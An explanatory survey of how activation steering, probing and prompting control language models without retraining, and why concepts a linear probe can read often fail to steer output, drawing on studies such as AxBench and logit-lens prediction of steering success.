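# Limits of controlling language models without training when the needed concept is poorly represented

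## What are steering, probing and prompting, and what does it mean for a concept to be represented?

Developers can change a language model's behaviour without further training. They can reword the prompt, or they can steer the model by editing the numbers it computes as it turns the prompt into an answer. Neither method changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training. Both methods are quick to apply and easy to undo, but they rely on what the model has already learned. If the model represents a concept only weakly, such as a distinction from a specialist trade, a prompt or an edit may do little to make the model use it.

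The extent of that restriction is unsettled, partly because researchers use "represented" in several senses. A model may lack a concept altogether, or it may hold the concept in a form that the chosen method does not reach. These failures look the same from outside because the output does not change in either case, so telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model turns text into a prediction.

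### From text to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe their workings as a running sum. The model looks up a vector, which is simply a list of numbers, for each token. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

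hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. In GPT-2 Small, it has 768 numbers. Aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens. Fₗ comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one token's vector at a time and consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them.

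After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition that the running sum is the only channel that carries information between parts of the model across layers and positions. This matters a great deal for control because anyone who alters the sum at layer 10 alters what layer 11 receives, and layer 11 then does its usual arithmetic on the new numbers.

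### Prompts, weight updates, steering vectors and probes

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) sorts ways of adapting a model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, steering changes the activations and fine-tuning changes the weights.

A prompt is the text that the model receives, including any instructions and worked examples. An ordinary, or hard, prompt consists of real tokens. A soft prompt consists of input vectors that an optimiser has adjusted and that need not correspond to any word. Finding a soft prompt takes training, although the model's own weights stay fixed.

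A weight update is any training that changes the model's parameters. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer computing resources because it learns only a small correction to a weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices.

A steering vector is a vector that a developer adds to the activations while the model generates text, in order to push the output towards some concept. The commonest recipe is the difference of means. A researcher collects contrastive examples, meaning texts that show the concept and matching texts that lack or oppose it, runs them all through the model and records the activation at one chosen layer, often at the last token. The steering vector is the gap between the two averages:

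v = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ = (1/n₊) Σ h(x) over the positive examples and μ₋ = (1/n₋) Σ h(x) over the negative ones

The developer then replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give harmful and harmless requests as a typical pair of example sets. The averaging does real work here. Two single sentences differ in length, topic and much else besides the concept, and the difference between their activations contains all of it, whereas over many pairs the accidental differences tend to cancel. There are other recipes, which optimise the vector directly or take it from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into many candidate concepts), but the rule for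 applying it is usually some version of the same addition.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's recorded activations, without changing the model. A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant, and classifies the concept as present when the result is positive. Training the probe means looking for a flat boundary with the positive examples on one side and the negative ones on the other. If such a boundary exists, the concept is linearly separable at that layer. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier might learn to work out the concept for itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

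### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector to make text more formal, or taking a weighted sum to detect formality, makes sense only if formality corresponds to something like a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that it does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized a version in which each concept, or "feature", has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present. The paper argues that this format suits a neural network because each layer begins with linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

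An old illustration of the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on one test but under 30% on a larger one. It lists sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have found directions, but also notes exceptions, such as models that place the days of the week around a circle or numbers along a spiral. Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore see little sense in asking whether the hypothesis is true in general, and think it can only be assessed for a particular concept, model, layer and body of text.

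A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and language surely involves more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues used very small networks to show how training can get around this limit. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions, by letting their directions overlap, is called superposition.

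Because the features in the pentagon overlap, measuready or steering one also affects the readings of others. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so measuring one feature along its own direction also picks up about 31% of each active neighbour. Likewise, steering by adding one unit of a feature raises the reading of each neighbour by about 0.31 units and lowers the reading of each of the two features on the far side by about 0.81 units. In a real model, with far more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but so many concepts share the space that steering towards one may still disturb others.

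Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to store m concepts in superposition, if at most k of them are active in any one text. A number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k) is enough if nonlinear methods can be used to recover the concepts. If a linear probe must be able to read every concept, the requirement rises to roughly k²·log m, which they prove is close to the minimum. In both cases the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the width of the layer, so lack of space is not an obvious reason for a concept to be missing. But storing a concept takes fewer dimensions if a linear probe doesn't have to read it, so the activations may contain concepts that no linear probe can find.

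Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector that writes a concept into the activation from the vector that reads it out. Suppose, in two dimensions, that "cat" has the writing direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probe that reads "cat" without interference from "happy" is then (1, −1), and the probe for "happy" is (0, 1). Steering along the cat probe raises the cat reading by 2 but also lowers the happy reading by 1, whereas steering along (1, 0) leaves the happy reading unchanged. The difference of means recovers (1, 0) if happy texts are equally common in both sets of examples.

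### Four states of a concept

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued over when an internal state counts as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the answers into three levels: the state carries information about something, the information is in a usable format, and the system uses it. Adding absence as the lowest level gives four levels for a concept in a language model.

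The lowest level is *absent*, where the activations carry no information about the concept. The three features that the pentagon network dropped when features were common are an example. If a concept is absent at a layer, nothing computed from that layer alone can recover it. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*). Strict absence is hard to establish in a language model, because the first layers hold a fairly complete record of the words, and the words usually contain some evidence about the concept. The model more plausibly lacks the processing that would turn those words into the concept. For practical purposes, a concept is absent when no reader of realistic power can extract it from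 the activations.

A concept can also be *present but not linearly readable*. Xu and colleagues use the example of an intercepted coded message, which contains the enemy's plans in full but is useless to anyone who cannot decipher it. They therefore define information relative to a class of readers. If the class contains only linear readers, their measure corresponds to what a linear probe can extract. Baker and colleagues point to the retina, whose signals contain an object's identity in a form that the brain must process much further. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two rarely active features can share a single number if one pushes it up and the other pushes it down. A reader that keeps only the positive part recovers the first feature almost perfectly, and one that keeps only the negative part recovers the second. The best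 linear reader explains only half of the variation in each.

Sometimes a probe performs poorly because the researcher has defined the concept differently from how the model represents it. Lee and colleagues cite a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, which could have been mistaken for evidence of a nonlinear representation, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

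A concept is *readable but unused* when a linear probe finds it but the model's output does not depend on it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and they note that a probe gives evidence only about whether the representation has formed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on the model's answer.

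The highest level is *readable and used*: a probe finds the concept, and changing it in the activation changes the output as changing it in the text would. Only an intervention can establish that the model uses the concept.

The ladder is simplified in one respect, because a model can use a concept that no single direction captures. For example, a model may represent weekdays as points on a circle. Using a concept therefore does not strictly require the rung below use. A concept can also be in different states at different layers of the same model.

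### A model with two numbers

A very small example shows how a concept can be perfectly readable and still useless for control. Suppose that a model's last activation has only two numbers, (h1, h2), and that the model must choose whether to open a reply with "Dear" or "Hi". The score for "Dear" is

y = 2·h1 + 0·h2

and its probability is 1/(1 + e^(−y)). Earlier layers set h1 to 1 if the incoming message is a letter and to −1 if it is a text message. They set h2 to 1 if the writer is formal and to 0 if not. The concept of interest is formality.

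The four possible messages are a formal letter at (1, 1), a formal text message at (−1, 1), a casual letter at (1, 0) and a casual text message at (−1, 0). A probe that checks whether h2 exceeds 0.5 classifies all four correctly. The formal messages average (0, 1) and the casual ones average (0, 0), so the difference of means is v = (0, 1), which is exactly the direction of formality.

Suppose we now steer the casual text message, which has a score of −2 and a 12% probability of "Dear". The activation becomes (−1, 1) with α = 1 and (−1, 100) with α = 100, but the score stays at −2 in both cases. More examples would not help, because v is already perfect.

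Changing the weight on h2 from 0 to 3 repairs the model, giving y = 2·h1 + 3·h2. The formal text message now scores 1, and the probability of "Dear" rises from 12% to 73%. Steering now works too, and with α = 1 the casual text message also reaches 73%. The activations hold the same information as before, but the output now depends on h2.

The same two numbers can illustrate the whole ladder.

| State of "formal" | Formal messages | Casual messages | Score for "Dear" | Best linear probe | Difference of means | Effect of steering on the score |
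|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2·h1 | 2 of 4 right | (0, 0) | None |
| Present but not linearly readable | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | 2·h1 | 3 of 4 right | (0, 0) | None |
| Readable but unused | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2·h1 | 4 of 4 right | (0, 1) | None |
| Readable and used | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, 0), (−1, 0) | 2·h1 + 3·h2 | 4 of 4 right | (0, 1) | Rises by 3α |

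In the second row, a message is formal when the two numbers have the same sign, so the sign of their product always shows whether it is formal. But the difference of means is zero, as it is when the concept is absent. Steering fails in three of the four rows, each for a different reason.

A prompt works no better in the two-number model with its original weights. An added instruction can change h1 and h2, but the score is still 2·h1. If the instruction leads the earlier layers to treat every message as a letter, "Dear" becomes likely for formal and casual messages alike, so the model still doesn't respond to formality. It would do so only if the prompt's wording made the earlier layers encode formality in h1, and whether such a wording exists depends on what those layers can compute.

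An edit can also produce the intended output without acting on the part of the network that normally carries the concept. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network with three hidden numbers that copies its input x to its output. The first number equals x but does not affect the output, the second is always 0, and the third equals x. The output is twice the second number plus the third. They took the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, and replaced the activation's component along it with the component from another input. With an original input of 1 and a replacement of 3, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 3. The edit seems to have found where the network keeps x, but it changed the output through the second number, which is normally inactive, and left the third unchanged.

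In some parts of real models, many directions have no effect on later computation. Inside each feed-forward network of GPT-2 Small, a matrix maps 3,072 numbers to only 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later. In the running sum between layers, a direction is less likely to have exactly zero effect, and "unused" there generally means that the effect is too small to matter.

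### Why fixed layers limit control

Let F stand for everything the model does after the layer where a developer intervenes. Steering changes the output from F(h) to F(h + αv) but leaves F itself unchanged. For small α, the change in a token's score is approximately α times v·∇F, where the gradient ∇F measures how sensitive that score is to each number in the activation. In the two-number model, the gradient is (2, 0) and the steering vector is (0, 1), so the product is zero. A real model is nonlinear, so the gradient varies from one text to the next and can change as α grows. A steering vector that has no effect when α is small may therefore have one when α is large, though perhaps not the one the developer wanted.

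Bigelow and colleagues arrive at a related limit from probability theory. They treat a model as choosing among a set of concepts it learned in pretraining. Examples in a prompt act as evidence for one concept over another, and steering shifts the odds the model assigns to concepts before any evidence, but neither adds a concept to the set. They tested the idea on behaviours they expected a capable model to manage, which leaves open what happens when the concept is missing.

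None of this determines where the limit lies. The later layers of a large model compute many things, and a concept without its own direction may still be reachable as a combination of other concepts, much as a reader can understand a new term defined in familiar words. Prompts and steering vectors both leave the weights fixed, but they enter the model at different points. A prompt enters at the first layer and can affect the computation in every layer, but it can produce only activations that some text produces. A steering vector added halfway through the model can act only through the remaining layers, but it can set activations to values that no text would produce.

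## If a probe can read a concept, can the model be steered with it?

Experiments have shown that a direction that detects a concept often fails to control it. Researchers often train a probe to detect a concept and then steer with the probe's direction, but some directions that detect a concept almost perfectly barely change the output. Examining how a direction acts on the model's output layer helps, but that method has mostly been successful on tasks with one-word answers.

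### What a probe's accuracy can show

If a probe succeeds on new texts, the activations must contain some evidence of the concept, because a probe cannot recover information that the layer has lost. But either the model or the probe may have worked out the concept from that evidence. In Xu and colleagues' example of a coded message, a powerful probe can itself decipher the message.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, then trained the same kinds of probe on random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

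A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one. The nonlinear probe's score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well on random tags, which it could only memorize.

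Control tasks have drawn criticism too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the control rewards memorisation in a way that language doesn't. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and selectivity is more useful as a warning sign than as an exact measure.

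Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads. One way to find out is to remove that information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises a method from Elazar and colleagues, who used a probe to locate a feature's direction, removed that direction from the activations and measured how the model's performance changed. Steering tests the same thing by increasing the activations along the direction instead.

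### Accurate probes that steer badly

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared detection and steering on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Linear probes averaged 0.940 and differences of means 0.942. For steering, a language model graded the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The difference of means averaged 0.239 and the probe 0.098. Neither method steered very well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well as the probe, even though the two detected concepts about equally well.

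Part of the reason is that a probe has to account for noise, which a steering vector doesn't need to do. Suppose that a concept raises two numbers in the activation by 1 each, and that unrelated features of the text give the second number nine times the variance of the first. The best linear probe then gives the first number nine times as much weight because it is less noisy. Steering along the probe therefore changes mainly the first number, although the concept raises both equally in real text. The difference of means is (1, 1), which matches the concept's effect on the activation.

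Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions ranging from a noise-adjusted probe to the difference of means in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering increases both the intended effect and the side effects, so they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe achieved only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. Across both concepts, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.60 to 0.89 for the differences of means, so a direction that detects a concept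 fairly poorly can still be the better one for steering.

A difference of means can also read a concept without controlling the behaviour of interest. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the distinction between gains and losses that exist only on paper and those realised by closing the account. People take different risks in the two situations. They computed a difference of means from 756 pairs of prompts in Gemma 3 4B, and it separated the two situations on new prompts. They then steered with it while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever direction they steered in. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the expertise of the model's audience. This could be read almost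 perfectly, but steering with it had no effect. The models do not seem to use either concept for the behaviours tested.

### Predicting steering with the logit lens

If probe accuracy is a poor guide, developers need some other way to tell in advance whether steering will work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an activation from a middle layer and shows which token that layer already favours. The measure is

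A_lin(l) = the share of prompts for which C(hₗ) gives the correct next token the highest score

where C is the output layer, meaning a rescaling of the activation followed by the unembedding matrix. The measure needs no training. Gemma-2-2B has about 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so guessing would score practically zero.

Billa also trains a nonlinear probe at each layer. A small network with 512 hidden units adjusts the activation, and the model's output layer then decodes the result with accuracy A_mlp. The gap A_mlp − A_lin is meant to measure how much information about the answer is present in a form that the output layer cannot yet decode.

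Billa first applied both measures to five groups of prompts in Gemma-2-2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. The model has 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. Logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in every group and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The nonlinear probe often succeeded much earlier. For example, on sequences it reached 91% at layer 5, while the logit lens did not pass 10% until layer 19. The largest gap was in geography, where the nonlinear probe reached 100% and the logit lens 28%.

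To measure steering, Billa picked one answer in each group, such as "9" in arithmetic, and computed the difference of means between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Adding this vector to the other prompts should raise the probability of "9", and the steering effect, ΔP, is the size of that rise. In a separate demonstration with full sentences, adding a vector from London to Paris at layer 22 made Gemma-2-2B continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the model, changed nothing.

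The logit lens hardly predicted which of the five groups would steer best (a correlation of 0.18), but the groups differ in their number of possible answers and in the form of their prompts. Billa therefore wrote 25 families that were more uniform, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, and about 88 prompts per answer. Gemma-2-2B had steering results for 24 of these families, and four other models had results for 23 each. A family's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across the five models, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the families in the same order.

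### Why a readable direction can miss the output

Billa contrasts this with an ordinary linear probe trained on the five original groups. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

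The explanation starts from the fact that the output layer is roughly linear, so adding a steering vector v to the activation changes the scores by about C(v):

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v)

If C(v) gives the target token a high score, steering makes that token more likely. If it favours unrelated tokens, those become more likely instead. In the two-number model from the previous section, the formality vector projects to zero. Billa computed C(v) for some of the concepts in Gemma-2-2B and ranked the whole vocabulary by score:

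| Concept | Highest logit-lens accuracy | Largest rise in target probability | Rank of target token in C(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid / liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 | 1 |
| Metal / wood | 0.375 | 0.167 | 1 |
| Europe / Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 | 3 |
| Mammal / bird | 0.415 | 0.132 | 8 |
| Even / odd | 0.265 | 0.006 | 15,198 |
| Natural / artificial | 0.000 | 0.000 | 220,916 |

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar result with sparse autoencoders. They scored each feature on how well it matches the input words that activate it and on how much it promotes its own words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in Gemma-2 detected the word "primary", but amplifying it had no effect until the model began repeating "school". Another promoted "hair", and amplifying it produced coherent sentences about hair. Discarding features with low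 output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

The projection C(v) leaves out every layer between the intervention and the output. That matters little near the end of the model, but a vector added at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B still has 22 layers to pass through, and its projection is a poor guide to what those layers will do with it. Early steering can also fail because its effect fades. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering with a probe's weights at a single layer moved the concept's reading there, but the change faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the change last to the output.

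The 93% figure is also less impressive than it looks. If the probe had to separate prompts with the target answer from the rest, as the paper's description suggests, the classes were very uneven. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so always predicting "no" would have been right 98% of the time, and between 88 and 99% across the five groups. The results of Wu and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker are better evidence that a model can't always be steered with a concept a probe can read, because they use AUROC, and always guessing the more common class gives only a chance-level AUROC.

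### Testing the three regimes

Billa uses the two accuracies to distinguish three regimes. If the nonlinear probe fails, the model does not yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method can work. If the probe succeeds but the logit lens fails, the concept is present in a nonlinear form, so steering with a difference of means fails, but a more elaborate method might work. If the logit lens succeeds, a difference of means is enough.

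The experiments don't establish the boldest of these claims, that no method can work. Billa steered only with differences of means, so the results cannot rule out optimised vectors or sparse autoencoders. The claim is also doubtful in principle, because a probe needs the concept to be in the activations already, whereas a steering vector can put it there. In the repaired two-number model, the score for "Dear" is 2·h1 + 3·h2. If the earlier layers always leave h2 at zero, no probe can find formality and the difference of means is zero, but adding (0, 1) still raises the score by 3. A developer could then make every reply more formal, although the model could not distinguish the messages that called for it.

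Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found similar evidence in a vision model trained to count shapes. They copied the middle-layer activation of one shape from a picture with two shapes to the same shape in a picture with only one. The model's answer changed from one to two, even though linear probes could read the count only poorly from such activations. A nonlinear probe might have done better, so this does not directly refute Billa, but it does show that a concept can be controlled even when a linear probe reads it poorly.

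The nonlinear probe can also err in the other direction, so a high A_mlp doesn't prove that the model has computed the answer. The probe has about 2.4 million parameters, and the paper reports no control task for it. The sequence prompts use days, months and letters, so the probe could learn that "Thursday" follows "Wednesday" and supply the answer from a layer that holds little more than the words. This might explain why it passed 50% on sequences as early as layer 1.

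Low logit-lens accuracy means only that one linear decoder, the output layer, cannot decode the concept, which may still be represented linearly. Billa also tried the tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer before applying the output layer. At layer 22 this raised accuracy on geography from 26% to 70%, so much of the apparently nonlinear information was linear but not yet in the form that the output layer decodes.

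The paper is also inconsistent about which concepts belong to the middle regime. It reports that the nonlinear probe exceeded 70% at layer 15 for all five groups, but elsewhere that the probe did not reach 50% until layer 19 on word changes and layer 20 on analogies, and never exceeded 65% on either. Billa's advice to try sparse autoencoders in this regime is a prediction left for future work to test.

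### How strong the prediction is

Much of the overall correlation comes from concept families with near-zero logit-lens accuracy, where the steering effect is also near zero. These families raise the correlation but don't help anyone choose among the others, a floor effect that Billa acknowledges. Among families with accuracy above 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B, but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures are based on only 9 to 14 families per model.

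The diagnostic is therefore better at ruling out concepts than at predicting which ones will steer well. In Gemma-2-2B, none of the 12 families with accuracy below 0.1 gained more than 0.024 in target probability, while the 12 families above 0.1 gained between 0.006 and 0.198.

Parity, the distinction between even and odd numbers, is the clearest exception, but the paper gives conflicting figures for it. The introduction gives its logit-lens accuracy as 0.02 and presents it as a concept that the method correctly predicts will not steer. A later passage puts parity-related concepts below 0.05. The discussion and the detailed tables give about 0.27, well above the threshold of 0.1 at which Billa calls steering likely to be viable. The lower figures may come from Llama-8B, one of the other four models, which the later passage names when it gives the steering effect for continents. The paper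 also reports two values for parity's steering effect, 0.003 and 0.006, and two for the target's rank, 13,440 and 15,198. Parity barely steers on any of these figures, although the logit-lens accuracy in the detailed figures for Gemma-2-2B predicted that it would.

The parity vector was also an eighth as long as the continent vector, and Billa added the vectors without rescaling them, so parity received a much weaker push. Lengthening the parity vector would probably not fix the steering, because scaling it doesn't change the ranking of tokens in C(v).

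Gender is a more doubtful exception because the paper reports two different steering effects for it. The discussion gives an accuracy of 0.50 but an effect of only 0.012, and attributes the small effect to the model already giving "she" a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. The table of all 25 families gives an effect of 0.151, among the largest in the set. In that table, the distinction between plants and animals is a better example of a failed prediction, with an accuracy of 0.489 and an effect of 0.038.

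Logit-lens accuracy is also a limited guide to concepts that a model represents poorly, because a low score could mean either that the concept is missing or that it is present but the output layer cannot reach it. Across the five original groups, accuracy was between 47 and 95% on prompts that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly and between 0 and 17% on those it got wrong, so a high score largely identifies things the model can already say without help.

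Many concepts that developers want to control also have no single word that the logit lens could detect. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) gives credibility, refusal and moral valence as examples. Billa tested refusal in a small Llama model and found that steering worked better in layers where harmful and harmless requests were easier to tell apart (a correlation of 0.945). But that test measured how well the two classes separated, not whether the logit lens found the right token, so it provides little evidence about the logit lens.

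### Late layers or middle layers

Billa also recommends steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy. This method found the best layer, or one almost as good, for four of the five original groups. For geography, it chose the final layer, where steering had 0.1% of the effect available at layer 22. Another table in the paper reports a perfect result for geography, but only because it excludes the final layer, where logit-lens readings are unusual. With that exclusion, the method works for all five groups. Always steering at the second-to-last layer would have done about as well in three groups and achieved 92% of the best effect in arithmetic and 79% in geography.

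For open-ended text, the rule can point to the wrong part of the model. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested emotion steering in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-layer model that accepts text, sound and images. Steering worked best around layers 19 and 20, but the emotion's name did not enter the logit lens's top 50 tokens until layer 23. The probe read emotion best at layer 27, the last one, although steering did almost nothing from layer 25 onwards. Steering at a single middle layer had about seven times the effect of steering at layer 27. The paper emphasises a 26-fold difference, but that compares steering at four middle layers with steering at layer 27 alone.

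Wu and colleagues also obtained better results from earlier layers. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference of means scored 0.297 at layer 10 and 0.178 at layer 20, whereas Billa found almost no effect at layer 13 of the same model. Wu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version and chose the best steering strength for each concept, which may explain some of the disagreement. The tasks probably matter too. A vector can change a single next token just by pointing at that token in the output layer. A longer text needs many different words, and when the vector is added halfway through the model, the later layers can still affect which words are produced.

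Probe accuracy also does not reliably show which layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of speech recognition models. In one model, the two were uncorrelated (0.004). In another, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layer for probing was next to the best layer for steering.

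## Can the separation of activations predict which concepts will steer?

For behaviours such as agreeableness or risk aversion, where the logit lens is little help, researchers have tried to predict steering from the contrastive examples. They measure the distance between the positive and negative activations relative to the spread within each group. On multiple-choice questions, this separation predicts fairly well which behaviours will steer on average, but not which individual prompts will respond. One study of open-ended text found no relationship, although it probably measured something else.

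### Some behaviours steer and others do not

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and goals. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and the model answers A or B. To get the steering vector, they filled in each answer in turn, recorded the activation at the answer letter and took the difference of means.

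They measured the model's preference for the behaviour as

m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋)

where a logit is a token's score before the softmax, y₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and y₋ is the other letter. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the test questions at each strength and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability. A steerability of 2 means that adding one more copy of the vector raises the preference by 2, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer over the other by e², or about 7.4. A slope of zero means that the vector does nothing, and a negative slope means that it works backwards.

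In both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, some behaviours had steep slopes and others had nearly flat ones. Questions within the same dataset also differed widely. In several datasets, almost half the questions moved in the wrong direction, and Tan and colleagues call these questions anti-steerable.

A vector that has nothing to do with the behaviour should also help with half the questions and hurt the rest. This would happen, for example, if the vector merely made the letter A more likely and A was the desired answer to half the questions. Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind even though they had assigned the letters at random, which should have cancelled any preference for a letter. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B. Most worked better when it was "Yes" than when it was "No". These biases explained much of the variation between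 questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although they differ in size, architecture and training data. Billa found a similar pattern with the logit lens. Its accuracy on a concept in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted the steering effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (0.85). The difficulty therefore seems to come mostly from the behaviour or its dataset rather than from the particular model. Tan and colleagues suggest that the data may be poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or that the model may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several.

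### Agreement between examples

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations. They took 36 datasets from the same collection, computed each vector from 250 pairs of examples and steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 500 test questions. They also tried seven prompt formats for producing the vectors, with and without instructions and worked examples.

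Steering moved 29 to 43% of the test questions in the wrong direction, depending on the format. An irrelevant vector would be expected to move 50% in the wrong direction. The share ranged from 3 to 50% across individual datasets. These figures count any drop in preference, however small, so the model's answer did not necessarily change.

Directional agreement between examples was one predictor of steering success. Each pair of activations has a difference, Δᵢ, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine between Δᵢ and v. It equals 1 if all the differences point the same way and is close to 0 if they have little in common. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

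*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a longer study of the same datasets, shows that disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

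The other predictor was how well the two groups separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues projected every activation onto the line through the two means and computed the discriminability index,

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected groups and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. In datasets that steered well, the groups formed two distinct clusters on this line, while in the least steerable datasets they overlapped. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer wrong-way questions.

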